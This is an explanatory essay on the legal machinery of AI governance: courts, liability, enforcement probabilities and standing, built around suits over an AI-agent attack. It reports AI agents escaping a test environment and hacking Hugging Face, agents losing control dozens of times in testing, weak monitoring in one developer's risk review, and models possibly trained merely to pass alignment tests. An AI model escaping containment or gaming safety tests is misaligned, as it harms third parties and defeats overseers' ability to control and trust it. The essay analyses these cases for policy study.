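# Standing, liability, contract and procedure in the governance of AI

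## Rules, institutions and how a legal case works

AI governance is the use of laws, courts, regulators, contracts and technical standards to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution) and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). By mid-2025 US state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, according to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). To put any of these bills into effect, a legal system also needs rules on who may go to court, which court hears the case, what the parties must prove and what a judge may order.

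Two cases before a court in San Francisco apply such rules to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack, and the state of California sued in November.

### Duties, and the rules about duties

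The standard distinction between primary and secondary rules comes from the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Primary rules impose duties on people to do something or refrain from it, whether they wish to or not. Secondary rules confer powers and set out how people may create, change or repeal a primary rule, or establish that someone has broken one. A requirement that developers test a model for hacking ability before they release it would be a primary rule. The rules that allow a state legislature to enact that requirement and a judge to decide whether a developer complied are secondary.

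Hart explained why a society needs secondary rules by imagining one that has only primary rules, which impose duties, and no legislature, courts or officials. When its members disagree about whether something is a rule, they have no text or official to consult, a defect Hart called uncertainty. The rules are also static, because they change only as fast as habits do, and in the extreme case nobody can even release a neighbour from an obligation. Disputes over whether someone broke an accepted rule can go on forever because nobody has the authority to end them. A "rule of recognition" cures the uncertainty by fixing what counts as law, such as whatever the legislature enacts. Rules of change allow deliberate amendment, and rules of adjudication give judges the power to decide disputes. Hart thought the lack of an authoritative judge was a much more serious defect than the lack of officials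 to carry out punishments, and noted that many societies had judges long before they had such officials.

Once judges have this power, their decisions also become a source of law, since a ruling that someone broke a rule is unavoidably a ruling on what the rule is. A judgment against one developer therefore matters to the next. Private parties hold a version of the same power. Two companies that sign a contract create duties that did not exist the day before, and Hart likened this to a limited power to legislate. (Terminology varies here: the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* files the power to make contracts under primary rules, while Hart's own chapter puts it with the secondary ones.)

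Philosophers still dispute whether Hart's scheme explains what makes something law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) sets out the main objections. Ronald Dworkin argued that judges also reason from principles of justice and fairness, which no social convention captures. Lon Fuller argued that a king whose rules are secret, retroactive and inconsistent has not made a legal system at all. A reader can use the distinction between a duty and the power to make or apply one without settling these disputes.

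Hadfield draws a similar distinction between substantive rules and legal infrastructure. Substantive rules set out what people must or must not do, and legal infrastructure is the set of rules, institutions and processes by which people make, apply and enforce them. Legal infrastructure is broader than Hart's secondary rules because it also includes offices and registers. For example, when a company registers to do business in an American state, it files the name and address of someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf. Without this filing, a person with a grievance may not know where to start a lawsuit, though the filing does not affect how the company must treat its customers. Hadfield's proposals for AI, such as a register of frontier models, would add to this legal infrastructure.

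### Tort, contract, regulation and crime

Suppose a frontier developer in California is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a hospital in Ohio, where it destroys several servers and the surgical schedule. The hospital turns ambulances away for three days. Repairs and cancelled operations cost it $5 million.

The hospital cannot sue the agent, because AI systems do not currently count as legal actors that can bear duties (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*). It has to bring any claim against a person or a company, and the type of claim depends on the branch of law.

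Tort law deals with wrongful harm between parties who may never have met. The most common tort is negligence, in which someone fails to take reasonable care and must answer for the resulting harm, usually by paying for it. Lawyers call this duty to answer liability. For some activities the law imposes strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was. Contract law enforces promises. If the hospital had bought the agent from the developer, it could sue over a broken term, and the two might have agreed in advance on the sum due for a breach. In this story they have no contract, so the hospital's claim is in tort.

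In regulation, public bodies set standards and can penalise a company for missing them, even if nobody has been harmed. Criminal law allows the state to punish, but prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes they must also prove a guilty state of mind, a concept that Kolt and colleagues think may not suit AI systems. In the hospital's case, prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company had that state of mind.

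Hart pictured a legal duty as a chain with somebody holding the other end. Officials hold it in criminal law. In civil law, which includes tort and contract, a private party holds it and may choose whether to enforce the duty. A hospital that wants to avoid publicity, for example, can choose not to pursue a claim.

### The hospital sues

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the party suing) tells the court what happened, how the defendant caused the harm and what the court should do. The facts it describes must support a claim that the law recognises. To claim negligence, the hospital must describe a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and damage caused by that failure. It might add a claim under a computer-crime statute if that statute contains a private right of action, which lets private parties, and not only officials, sue over a violation.

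Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit suing OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, relies on California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it also invokes a state provision, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Anthropic, another frontier developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

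If the facts the hospital alleges do not amount to a legal claim, the developer can ask the judge to dismiss the case before filing an answer. The hospital runs some risk of this because courts in many states refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. Its case is stronger if its servers were wrecked than if it only lost bookings. A dismissal at this point usually means that the hospital never sees the developer's internal records.

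The plaintiff also needs standing, which means a sufficient stake in the dispute. The hospital clearly has standing. A civic group that merely disapproved of the developer's testing would probably lack it, at least in federal court, and the judge would dismiss its case without deciding whether the developer had done anything wrong.

The hospital must next choose a court, and the United States has two court systems side by side. State courts can hear almost anything and handle about 90% of American cases, according to the Judicial Learning Center, including most tort and contract disputes. Federal courts hear only certain civil cases, mainly those under federal law or the Constitution, those that involve the US government, and disputes between residents of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. The hospital's case qualifies on the last ground. A federal judge would still apply state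 law to the claim, according to RVCC's textbook chapter *Courts and the Legal Process*. Federal courts hear such disputes to protect an out-of-state party from possible bias in the other side's home court.

The court must also have power over the defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. A California court has it over a company with its headquarters in California. It is less clear that an Ohio court would, because the damage happened there but the developer never aimed anything at Ohio. The hospital must then deliver the complaint to the developer, which is called service of process. If the court lacks power over the developer, or the hospital does not serve the complaint properly, the judge can dismiss the case, though the hospital can usually start again. The hospital is worse off if it cannot find out whose agent broke in, because then it has nobody to serve. Hadfield expects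 this problem to grow as agents work further from their users. In federal court, a properly served defendant generally has 21 days to answer, and one that ignores the complaint risks a default judgment, in which the court may grant what the plaintiff asked for, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Procedures* describes.

The plaintiff also has to file before a deadline. Statutes of limitations typically allow a few years for a tort, counted from the injury or from when the plaintiff should have discovered it. If the hospital files late and the developer objects, the claim fails however strong it is. The deadline also makes the earlier mistakes more serious, because a hospital that spends two years in the wrong court may be too late to file in the right one.

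A case that survives these objections reaches discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. This is probably the most valuable stage for the hospital, since the developer holds nearly everything it needs, including the agent's logs, the design of the test environment and any warnings from staff. The hospital's lawyers can also question engineers under oath. They look for a gap between what the developer did and what a careful developer would have done, a standard that is hard to define in a new industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The developer could cite that as normal practice, but the hospital could answer that the whole industry is careless, and a court may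 agree.

If discovery turns up too little, the developer can move for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can grant when no factual dispute needs one and the law clearly favours one side. More often the parties settle. According to the guide for journalists on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, "the overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial. The terms of a settlement often stay secret. The hospital gets its money sooner by settling, but no judge rules on what care the developer owed, so the next victim has no precedent to cite.

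At trial the hospital has the burden of proof. It must prove every element of its claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. If the evidence on any element is evenly balanced, the hospital loses. It could convince the jury that the agent came from the developer's servers and still lose because it could not show that careless containment let the agent out. Once the hospital's last witness has finished, the developer can ask the judge to end the case on the ground that an essential element lacks proof. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, and its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties accept something less.

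A hospital that wins still needs a remedy. Compensatory damages would cover the servers and the lost income, and in some cases a court adds punitive damages to deter others. If the hospital proves the wrong but hardly any loss, it may receive a token sum such as $1. If the developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what the court awards, the hospital cannot collect in full. The hospital may also want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, for instance to halt the tests until the developer has secured them. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order of at most 14 days without first notifying the other side. A preliminary injunction requires notice and can last until the trial ends. If the judge refuses both, the developer can continue the tests during the case.

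The losing side can appeal. An appeal from one of the 94 federal district courts goes to a court of appeals, and the case can then go to the US Supreme Court, which usually doesn't have to take it. States have their own appeal courts, with a state supreme court at the top. State courts have the final say on state law, as U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* explains, so Ohio and California could reach different answers about how much care a developer owes. Appeal judges mostly look for legal errors in the trial record, without hearing the witnesses again, and uphold the judgment if they find none that matters.

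### Attorneys general and agencies

The hospital is one of several possible enforcers. Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue on behalf of the public without having suffered any loss, as California's has done against OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's unfair-competition law and its law of public nuisance, which covers conditions that endanger the community. As the title indicates, the state wants the danger removed and the company penalised. Civil penalties go to public funds, so a suit like this would not by itself repay the hospital's $5 million.

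An attorney general can also subpoena documents before suing anyone, which a private plaintiff ordinarily cannot do, but this power has limits in practice. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, though according to the same complaint the company admitted it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. Other states have stopped short of a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand by 15 states for information.

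Agencies are public bodies that a legislature has given power over a particular field. They write detailed rules under a statute, and many can inspect, license and fine. For example, the Food and Drug Administration registers medical devices and their makers, so it knows who is responsible for a faulty infusion pump before any patient complains. But attorneys general and agencies choose their cases, and the hospital generally cannot force either to take up its case.

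### European Union law

The EU relies more on regulation before harm occurs. Hadfield traces its AI Act to product-safety law. The 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI and their risks, and lawmakers added requirements for generative models only late in the process, after the release of ChatGPT. The Act requires some developers to run a risk-management system but leaves much of the detail to private standard-setting bodies. A hospital in Munich that wanted compensation would sue in a national court, under a mix of German and EU rules. There would be no civil jury, and the hospital would usually see far less of the developer's internal paperwork than American discovery allows.

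## Why rules may depend on the institutions that apply them

The Ohio hospital could go uncompensated, however careless the developer had been, if it missed a filing deadline or won against a company with no money. Cases like this suggest that governing transformative AI depends as much on legal infrastructure as on substantive rules. Hadfield makes a similar argument, that debates about AI law focus on what to require of developers and take for granted the institutions that would produce and apply those requirements.

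The argument for the thesis has three premises. A rule changes what people do only if someone can invoke it. The companies that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them. And the technology changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules for it. If these premises are true, a legislature could draft an excellent rule and still achieve little, because the people who must enforce or update it cannot do so.

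### Someone to invoke the rule

Frontier developers write their own safety policies and can weaken them if no outsider can enforce them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, about the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin objects that it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, alone if need be, when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin could criticise the change in public, but a voluntary policy gives critics little basis for a lawsuit. A statute can have a similar weakness if only one agency can enforce it and that agency has other priorities.

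Companies sometimes follow rules that nobody can enforce. Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly steps, including strict biological safeguards, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. So the premise is false if it means that an unenforced rule has no effect. But an unenforced rule gives no protection once a company changes its mind, and it doesn't bind competitors that never agreed to it.

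### Knowledge inside the companies

A regulator who wants to know whether a car is safe can buy one and crash it. Hadfield points out that outside researchers could study most earlier technologies by taking the product apart, reading the patent and using publicly known physics or chemistry to predict how it would behave. But frontier models cost too much for a university to reproduce, and trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements cover how companies build them. Outsiders can send a chatbot test questions, for instance about self-harm, but they can't learn from this how often real users ask such questions or which filters shaped the answers, and the company may change the model the next day.

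METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report directly test how much this matters. In that report, the company argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published a redacted version, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the fuller internal one for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

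So a regulator with only the public version would probably have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR described its own review as fairly light. The reviewers relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing.

METR had much wider access for its November review of the same report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But after seeing private data, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

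*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement doesn't contradict these figures, but if a statute required extra safeguards once AI had doubled a company's research speed, an official would need to know whether the speedup was 1.3 or 1.97, and only the private version would help.

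METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions mean that most of the public still can't check METR's conclusions and has to trust its judgment.

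The reviews support the knowledge premise well, but they also show that outsiders can obtain private knowledge without a court order. METR has no legal power over Anthropic and got its access by agreement. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, still finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But this access depends on the company's consent, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

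A regulator with full access to developers' files would still share the developers' uncertainty about some risks. Hadfield suggests that company insiders may be the only people who know the answers to some questions about risk, but on several points the insiders do not seem to know. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain. Drawing on work on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra adds that a good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them, and that the companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

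### Rules that arrive late

Hadfield describes how, in mid-2025, an AI agent could not buy groceries until its user had typed in a name and credit card details. A legislator writing detailed rules for agents then would sensibly have built them around the user at the keyboard, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later had no such user.

Governments have mostly responded to this problem by leaving the details out. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to disclose the results of certain tests for dangerous capabilities but did not specify which tests to run. The next administration repealed it in January 2025. A 2024 Chinese draft standard was more specific, requiring a generative model to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank. Officials can check this easily, but developers can train a model for the question bank,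 and a good score gives little information about dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the questions.

A defender of rules could reply that legislators don't need details, because the standard "take reasonable care" has applied to one new technology after another without being rewritten. This reply weakens the premise.

When a general rule requires reasonable care, judges, juries and agencies must decide what that means for a test environment holding an AI agent that can hack its way out. Such rules work when technology changes fast only if the people applying them can learn quickly enough.

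### What "as much as" can mean

On the weakest reading of the thesis, a rule achieves little or nothing without institutions. This is easy to accept but doesn't prove much, because AI governance also needs electricity, and nobody would say that it depends on electricity as much as on rules.

On a stronger reading, institutions multiply a rule's effect, so a modest rule that people can enforce may achieve more than a strict one that they can't. Enforcement multiplies the effect of bad rules too. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises bans on AI-enabled legal advice. If that criticism is right, a state that enforced its ban more strictly would make its residents worse off.

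Institutions can replace the detail of a rule, but some duty has to exist already. A public register of frontier models, for example, could make developers disclose what they know without setting any safety standard, but the duty to register is itself a rule. In a negligence case, a jury can decide what a careful developer would have done even if no statute mentions AI testing. It does so by applying the duty of care, which is also a rule. The three premises support the claims that institutions are necessary and that they multiply a rule's effect. They don't support the most ambitious reading, that institutions can replace substantive rules.

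### A $100 million penalty

Some invented numbers make the multiplying effect easier to see. Suppose a statute sets a penalty of $100 million for releasing a frontier model without required tests. There is a 0.8 chance that someone detects a violation, a 0.5 chance that someone has the right to sue, a 0.4 chance that they prove the case and a 0.5 chance that they collect the money. If the four chances are independent, the expected penalty is:

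$100 million × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $8 million

A company that would earn an extra $20 million by skipping the tests comes out $12 million ahead on average. The legislature could change the fine or any of the links:

| Change | Chance that the company pays | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | $8 million |
| Double the fine to $200 million | 8% | $16 million |
| Raise the chance that someone can sue from 0.5 to 1 | 16% | $16 million |
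| Raise the chance of proof from 0.4 to 0.8 | 16% | $16 million |
| Raise the chance of detection from 0.8 to 1 | 10% | $10 million |
| Double both the fine and the chance of proof | 16% | $32 million |
| Let nobody sue | 0% | $0 |
| Let nobody sue, and raise the fine to $10 billion | 0% | $0 |

Doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the probability of one link, and in this sense the outcome depends as much on institutions as on the rule. Neither change alone would deter the company with $20 million to gain, but both together would. The equivalence has a limit because no probability can exceed 1. Perfect enforcement would raise the expected penalty to $100 million, and only a larger fine could raise it further. It also matters which link the legislature improves. Adding 0.1 to the probability of proof raises the expected penalty by $2 million, while adding 0.1 to the probability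 of detection, which is already high, raises it by $1 million.

The links are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose that half of all violations leave good internal records. These are always detected, and a plaintiff could prove 70% of them. The other half leave poor records, so the chance of detection is 60% and the chance of proof is only 10%. The averages are still 80% and 40%, but the expected penalty is now $9.5 million, because the violations that are more likely to be detected are also easier to prove.

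Dependence can also cancel the benefit of a larger fine. A company that could pay $100 million may be insolvent at $200 million. If doubling the fine halves the chance of collecting it, the expected penalty stays at $8 million. A larger fine also gives the company a reason to hire better lawyers and keep fewer records, which lowers the chance of proof. In other cases, a change to one step makes another more likely to succeed. If more people have the right to sue, an employee who knows about a violation has more people to tell, so detection becomes more likely. An analyst can avoid assuming independence by defining each step's probability of success as conditional on the success of the earlier steps. The multiplication is then exact, but anyone who changes one number has to check whether the others change too.

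### Prohibitions and halts

The same arithmetic counts against building institutions first and leaving the rules for later. If the law sets no penalty for an act, the expected penalty is zero however good the courts are. But negligence and nuisance law already impose some duties on AI developers, so institutions have some rules to apply. It is less clear that these general duties cover the risks people worry about most.

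Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues for building capacity first, an approach called "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if transformative AI arrives. They would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, and make it easier for agencies to hire technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Bullock cites as an early success, has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Officials who have this information can write a better prohibition later. Bullock thinks these steps would not significantly hinder innovation, and accepts that people who are confident that the benefits of strict rules outweigh the drawbacks will find the plan too weak. But Bullock gives no test for when a government should start to use its new powers, so a government could keep preparing until it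 was too late.

People who fear that humanity will lose control of its AI systems want a binding limit on AI development, or a halt. Penalties and lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and after a loss of control there might be no court left to hear the case. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider this risk urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

A halt would need institutions as well. Somebody would have to define which training runs must stop, find the ones companies hide, and have the power to shut them down, in more than one country. Cotra expects a lasting reduction in the risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and across borders. Cotra thinks even the prerequisites for discussing such standards are missing, starting with a shared understanding of how large the risk is now and what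 companies are doing about it.

Still, some limits demand much less of institutions than others. An inspector could enforce a cap on the computing power used to train a model by counting chips and reading electricity meters, without judging whether the model is dangerous. Enforcing a ban on unsafe models would require the science that Cotra finds missing. A cap could therefore start sooner and work with weaker institutions, though it would also stop some harmless projects. The choice of rule changes the chances of detecting and proving a violation, which is a difficulty for the idea that institutions simply multiply a rule's effect.

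### Is existing law enough?

Others think a society's existing institutions are enough. In the libertarian version that Bullock describes, governments would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone. California's suit against OpenAI gives this view some support, because it rests on general state laws that were not written for AI. Whether those laws fit the facts is for the court to decide.

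The idea that AI is a "normal technology" gives a more fundamental reason for confidence in existing law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a separate species. In their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress does. If they are right, courts and legislatures have more time to adapt than the pace of model releases suggests.

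Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but add that these "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They do not conclude that existing law adapts well enough. They would probably accept much of the thesis but reject Hadfield's reason for it, that transformative AI is not a normal technology and normal legal methods will not be enough to regulate it.

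Much of this disagreement depends on how harm reaches people. A hospital may take years to adopt a new diagnostic system, which gives regulators time to study it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a developer's test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption gives courts no extra time to deal with that kind of harm.

### Institutions and political power

A more sceptical objection is that institutions merely reflect political power. If AI companies have enough influence, they will get weak regulators and narrow rights to sue, and designing better institutions will not address the underlying cause. Hadfield lists several ways in which companies gain influence over regulators, including campaign finance, jobs for former officials, and officials' lack of time and expertise. Elected leaders can also control regulators. A reader commenting on Bullock's essay noted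 that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader doubted that the agency could build independent expertise under those conditions.

A more specific example is Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill, which would have preempted, or overridden, significant parts of state law. Calvin charged that some of the language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments, while the federal government would have faced a very high bar to block anything itself. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its wider record by saying it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California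 AI law, than the one that passed.

Power does shape institutions, as the objection says, but it also shapes substantive rules, so the objection gives no reason to work on rules instead. Companies also don't always get their way once an institution exists. The Hugging Face attack set a nonprofit and many states against OpenAI, and a company in that position would have to win over each one separately or persuade Congress to preempt state law. Preemption is valuable to a developer because it could end the right to sue under state law in all 50 states at once, which would reduce the expected penalty under those laws to zero, whatever the fine.

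## Standing: who may ask a court to act

Preemption takes away an existing right to sue. Many people who fear advanced AI have no such right, at least in federal court, because they lack standing. A patient whose operation the Ohio hospital cancelled has a clear stake in what the developer did, but a teacher in Oregon who read about the attack and now fears a worse one probably doesn't have enough of a stake to sue.

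### The federal test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to require that a plaintiff have standing, and it set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court's decision must be likely to remedy it.

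In *Lujan*, conservationists challenged a rule that exempted projects abroad from part of a wildlife law. Two members had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back some day. The Court found no imminent injury because neither had definite plans to return. The law allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not open the federal courts to people with no injury of their own.

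The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to foreigners and thought the government would listen in. The Court ruled five to four that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs rested on a chain of guesses about what officials would do. Some of them had paid to travel abroad instead of using the phone. The Court refused to count that expense as an injury, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money to avoid a feared harm. It acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later decisions treat this as an alternative test.

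In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose misleading flags had stayed in its files. The Court added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction but not, on its own, a claim for damages.

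Judges defend these limits mainly on separation-of-powers grounds. If anyone could sue over any unlawful act, unelected judges would supervise policy that voters had entrusted to Congress and the president. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court said the test screens out people with "only a general legal, moral, ideological, or policy objection". Another reason is that plaintiffs with something to lose tend to bring better evidence. The test also protects victims who would rather not sue.

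### A risk of 1 in 200,000

None of these decisions gives a number for how likely a future injury must be. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, tried to calculate one in 2006. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had challenged exemptions to a treaty ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. In March, Randolph (2006), writing for three judges, held that the group lacked standing. The judges calculated that even if NRDC's members were immortal, about 12,000 years would pass before the exemptions killed one of them.

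Five months later the same judges withdrew that opinion. The D.C. Circuit (2006) now looked at the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer, about 1 in 200,000 per person. NRDC had roughly 490,000 members, so two to four of them could expect to develop cancer because of the exemptions, and the court accepted that as an injury. It then denied NRDC's petition on the merits (ELR, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, 2006).

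The court soon became more cautious. In a case about tyre-pressure monitors, Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that a weak safety rule raised its members' risk of a crash. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence on standing and eventually found that the group lacked it. The court required proof of both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. Sturkie and Logan (2011) compared four of the court's increased-risk cases from 2006 to 2008 and found that its analysis varied with the type of case. They also describe how David Sentelle, who became chief judge in 2008, repeatedly criticised such claims.

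The Supreme Court made the NRDC method harder to use in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). It rejected the argument that a group with hundreds of thousands of members must, statistically, include some whom a forestry rule would harm. The group must name a member who would be harmed, unless the challenged conduct affects all its members. Legal scholars are unsure how much of the NRDC ruling survives. Mank (2011) acknowledges having changed position somewhat on this question since an earlier article, which argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

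### A 1% risk that everyone shares

Suppose a plaintiff could prove a 1% chance that a frontier model will kill nearly everyone within ten years. This is 2,000 times the risk in the NRDC case, and the injury is much worse. But the plaintiff can't use the NRDC court's reasoning about a large membership. If *n* members each face an independent risk *p*, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*. Here the members' risks aren't independent, because either nearly everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance stays at about 1% however many members a group has.

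| Members in the group | Chance that at least one gets cancer (1 in 200,000 each) | Chance that at least one dies in the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 1% |
| 490,000 | 91% | 1% |

The NRDC judges could be fairly confident that the exemptions would hurt some member of the group, whereas a judge in the catastrophe case would have to accept a 99% chance that none of the plaintiffs would ever be injured.

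Imminence is therefore the element most likely to fail. A 1% chance with no date is not "certainly impending". It might count as a "substantial risk", since few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, but the Supreme Court has never said how likely a harm must be to qualify. The plaintiff would also struggle to prove that the chance is 1%. NRDC could rely on models of how ozone loss leads to cancer, whereas estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe rest mostly on expert judgment.

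Particularity should be less of an obstacle, because death is a personal injury to each person who dies, even if everyone does. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that a widely shared injury can still be concrete. It gave the example of a mass tort, in which thousands of people suffer the same harm and each can sue.

The last element, whether a court could remedy the injury, depends on whom the plaintiff sues. If five companies contributed equally to the 1% risk, stopping one would reduce it by at most 0.2 percentage points, and perhaps not at all if its rivals took over the work. A reduction of 1 in 500 is large compared with the risk in the NRDC case, but the plaintiff would have to show that stopping the company would achieve it.

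In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a similar claim for lack of standing. Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate, had asked for an order to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. Hunt wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, that OpenAI itself had called for these measures. The judge quoted an earlier California ruling, in which the court reminded plaintiffs worried about AI that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge underlined words such as "could" and "may" in the complaint and found every harm too speculative. Hunt had not shown that AI would affect a safety expert differently from any other resident. An order against OpenAI would also leave similar companies free to operate in Hawaii.

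The ruling is a poor test of the 1% case because Hunt's complaint listed possible damage to tourism, jobs and the Hawaiian language, and the judge could dismiss most of these harms as vague without deciding whether a measured risk of death would be enough. The judge allowed Hunt to try again, and Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt filed an amended complaint and a new request for a restraining order within weeks.

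Plaintiffs can now cite real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, but a past victim must still show that another attack is likely before a federal court will consider an injunction. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) that a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they would probably choke him again. Courts must also decide what counts as the same danger, and a court might accept that one hack makes another likely but see no connection between hacking and human extinction. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, suggests that American law is better at stopping people from repeating roughly the same behaviour that has already killed someone.

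### What an AI tool could do

Standing in smaller cases also depends on the difference between what an AI system could do and what it did. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could have read medical and financial details. A federal court in California ruled in July 2026 that they had no standing to claim damages because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini accessed or used. They also had no standing to seek an injunction because they could avoid any future risk by turning the feature off. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, expects the ruling to matter in a growing number of AI privacy cases.

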